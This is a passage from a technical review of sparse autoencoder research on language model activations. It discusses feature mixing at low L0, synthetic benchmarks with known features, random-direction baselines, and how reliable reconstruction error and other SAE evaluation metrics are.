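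Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that the true dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error when L0 is too low. Their argument resembles the one for shrinkage under L1. Tilting a latent by a small amount $\varepsilon$ towards another feature adds error proportional to $\varepsilon^2$ on inputs where the tilt doesn't help. The tilt also removes error proportional to $\varepsilon$ on inputs where the SAE has dropped that other feature because L0 is too low to include it. For a small enough $\varepsilon$, the reduction is larger than the increase.

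A smaller experiment confirmed that training moves an SAE away from the true features when its L0 is too low, even if it starts at the correct solution. Five features were each on for 40% of inputs, so the true L0 was 2, while the SAE's L0 was 1.8. When one feature was positively correlated with the other four, the latents for those four each picked up some of its direction. When the correlation was negative, they picked up a negative amount. No mixing appeared when the features were uncorrelated.

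The proof does not fully explain this pattern. It assumes an SAE without biases, for which a tilt towards the dropped feature lowers the error even if the two features are negatively correlated. The hedging example suggests that a decoder bias can supply the average amount of a feature, so that a tilt can lower the error only through the correlation between the features.

Negative mixing could be common in language models because most subjects rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative amount of "Harry Potter".

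An SAE that starts training with too low an L0 can keep wrong latents even after the L0 is corrected. SAEs that began with an L0 of 2 and ended at the correct L0 still had many wrong latents, whereas those that began at 20 and moved gradually to 11 learned the correct features.

### The right L0 for a language model

Nobody knows how many features are active in a real activation, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for indirect signs of the true L0. If many latents contain some of the same feature, their decoder columns should overlap more. In the synthetic experiments, the average absolute cosine between columns was lowest at the true L0.

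They trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. At low L0, the overlap between columns rose sharply. The SAEs did best on sparse probing at an L0 of about 200, just above the point where this rise began. Sparse probing tests how well a classifier can recognise a concept from a handful of latents. Most of the published SAEs they surveyed had an L0 below 100.

If 200 is roughly right, a better frontier may partly reflect more mixing in most of the comparisons in earlier sections. But the estimate is rough. On one layer of Gemma, the overlap was nearly flat over a wide range of L0, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider the measure better for ruling out a very low L0 than for finding the best one.

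### Benchmarks with known features

Fifty orthogonal features are much simpler than those of a language model. The benchmark in *SynthSAEBench* has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 active at once. Some features are correlated, and two thirds belong to hierarchies in which a specific feature can fire only if a more general one does. The standard test uses SAEs with 4,096 latents, because real SAEs probably also have fewer latents than there are features.

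The designs ranked differently on reconstruction than on feature recovery. Matryoshka SAEs had a relatively high error but matched the true directions best, while matching pursuit SAEs again had low error but poor recovery. Matryoshka SAEs were also best at firing when the right feature was present, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of about 0.88. Supervised classifiers trained on the same activations averaged 0.97 on the 4,096 most common features, so the information was available in the activations. Strengthening the correlations between features raised the variance the SAEs explained but slightly lowered their F1 scores, as one would expect from hedging.

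Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, ran a harder test, with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and about 20 active at a time. The SAEs had the right width and L0. When some features were much more common than others, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs all explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the others, with about the same error, recovered only 7% to 9%, mainly the most common ones.

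An explained variance of 71% is not especially high, and the task may be close to impossible for an ordinary encoder. By the rough estimates given earlier, a linear map needs about 400 dimensions to read 20 active features out of 3,200, and a search needs about 100. Many different dictionaries do about equally well, which is unsurprising with so much interference.

Korznikov and colleagues also trained the four designs on the activations from *SynthSAEBench*. The table gives their results at an L0 of 20. Recovery is the average cosine similarity between each true feature and its closest latent.

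| Design | Variance explained | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 89.7% | 0.64 |
| JumpReLU | 84.4% | 0.44 |
| BatchTopK | 79.9% | 0.32 |
| Matryoshka | 77.3% | 0.31 |

They present these results as confirming the gap between reconstruction and recovery, but the two columns rank the designs in the same order. Matryoshka SAEs rank last here, although they recovered features best in the benchmark's own tests. This may be because *SynthSAEBench* measures recovery by pairing latents and features one to one, or because the SAEs were trained differently. TopK and BatchTopK SAEs had almost the same error on Gemma 2 2B, so the gap of ten percentage points between them here suggests that the BatchTopK SAEs trained badly. Synthetic tests show that an SAE can reach a low error without learning the correct features, but so far their results differ on which designs are most affected.

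### Dictionaries close to random directions

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues asked how well an SAE would score if it could not learn much. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and restricted some of them in one of three ways:

- A frozen decoder kept its random initial directions throughout training.
- A "soft-frozen" decoder could change, but each column had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.
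- A frozen encoder kept its random rows, so training could adjust only the thresholds and the decoder.

The table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160, using the better of two random initialisations for each restriction. Probing is the accuracy of a classifier that uses a single latent, and guessing would score 0.50. Editing measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about a subject, such as the country a city is in, without altering others.

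| SAE | Variance unexplained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 14.8% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 21.5% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 43.0% | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 52.5% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The fully trained SAE scored 0.90 on an automated interpretability test, and the soft-frozen one scored 0.88. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current evaluations cannot certify that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

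That conclusion is convincing for probing and editing, where random directions do nearly as well as trained ones, but less so for reconstruction. The abstract leaves reconstruction out of the scores that the baselines match, but the main text includes it. Compared with the fully trained SAE, the soft-frozen SAE had 45% more error and the SAE with a frozen decoder had nearly three times as much. Across layers, models and designs, the fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, but they did significantly better in only 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

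The columns of a soft-frozen decoder can also move substantially. Each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, so it can turn by up to 37 degrees and reach a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that direction. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so the columns can align with real features much more closely than random directions would. The encoder is free to learn which inputs activate each latent, and the interpretability score depends on those inputs, not on the decoder.

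The soft-frozen SAEs still explained about as much variance as fully trained ReLU SAEs. By this measure, replacing ReLU and L1 with a newer design reduces error about as much as letting the decoder directions move freely. A ReLU SAE could therefore easily have a higher reconstruction error than a newer design, even if its features were better.

### Distortions that leave no residual

Sorting the residual into training artifacts, budget error and properties of the activations cannot account for all the harm that training does. The formula from Engels and colleagues adds up the difference between each true contribution, $w_i y_i$, and the learned one, $\hat{w}_i \hat{y}_i$. For an owl under absorption, the two differences are

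$$\underbrace{p - 0}_{\text{bird}} \;+\; \underbrace{c - (p + c)}_{\text{owl}} \;=\; p - p \;=\; 0$$

Both latents are wrong, but their errors cancel, so the residual is zero. No analysis of the residual could detect the problem, whether by linear prediction or by refitting the values of the active latents.

Low L0 has a related effect. In the experiment with 50 features, the true dictionary left an error of 4.88 because it had to drop features, which is budget error. Training lowered the error to 2.73 by spreading the dropped features over other latents. By the definition used here, the difference of 2.15 counts as a training artifact of the true dictionary, since other weights remove it at the same width and L0. Correcting the latents would bring this error back, so a method that prevents mixing could make the latents more accurate but the residual larger.

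This also affects the earlier estimate of how much replacing L1 and ReLU reduces the error. That estimate does not separate the contributions of better features and more effective mixing to the newly explained variance.

### The case for keeping the frontier

Researchers who compare autoencoders by sparsity and reconstruction error usually use other measures too. Gao and colleagues also measured how much the reconstructions worsened the language model's predictions, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues had people rate how interpretable the latents were.

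The result from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso applies when L0 is too low. With orthogonal features and enough latents, the true dictionary reconstructs the input perfectly at the true L0, so a dictionary that mixes features can't have a lower error. Comparing designs at a higher L0 should therefore reduce the problem, but it would not remove it from SAEs with too few latents. When the researchers trained SAEs with 25 latents on the 50 features, some hedging remained even at the best L0.

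The other measures also have serious faults. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited the metrics in SAEBench partly by scoring four quite different SAEs repeatedly during training. Mean squared error separated them more cleanly than any other metric. Scores on two of the other metrics, which remove selected latents and measure the effect on classifiers, could get worse as training went on. On synthetic data, one of those two metrics scored a perfect SAE lower than 11 of 35 trained ones.

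Chanin also trained four variants of the Matryoshka design, each from three random starting points. The differences between variants were reliably larger than chance on only seven of 34 metrics, four of which measured reconstruction. On several of the other 27, a different variant scored best from each starting point. A researcher who ignored the frontier and used one of those metrics to choose a variant would mostly be choosing at random.

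The audit shows that reconstruction error is a precise measure, but the audit did not test whether SAEs with lower error learn better features. In *SynthSAEBench*, the matching pursuit SAEs had lower error without having better features. A large gap in error can still be informative, as it was for the frozen decoders. But the gaps between Gated, JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs are only a few percent, small enough that a little extra mixing could produce them.
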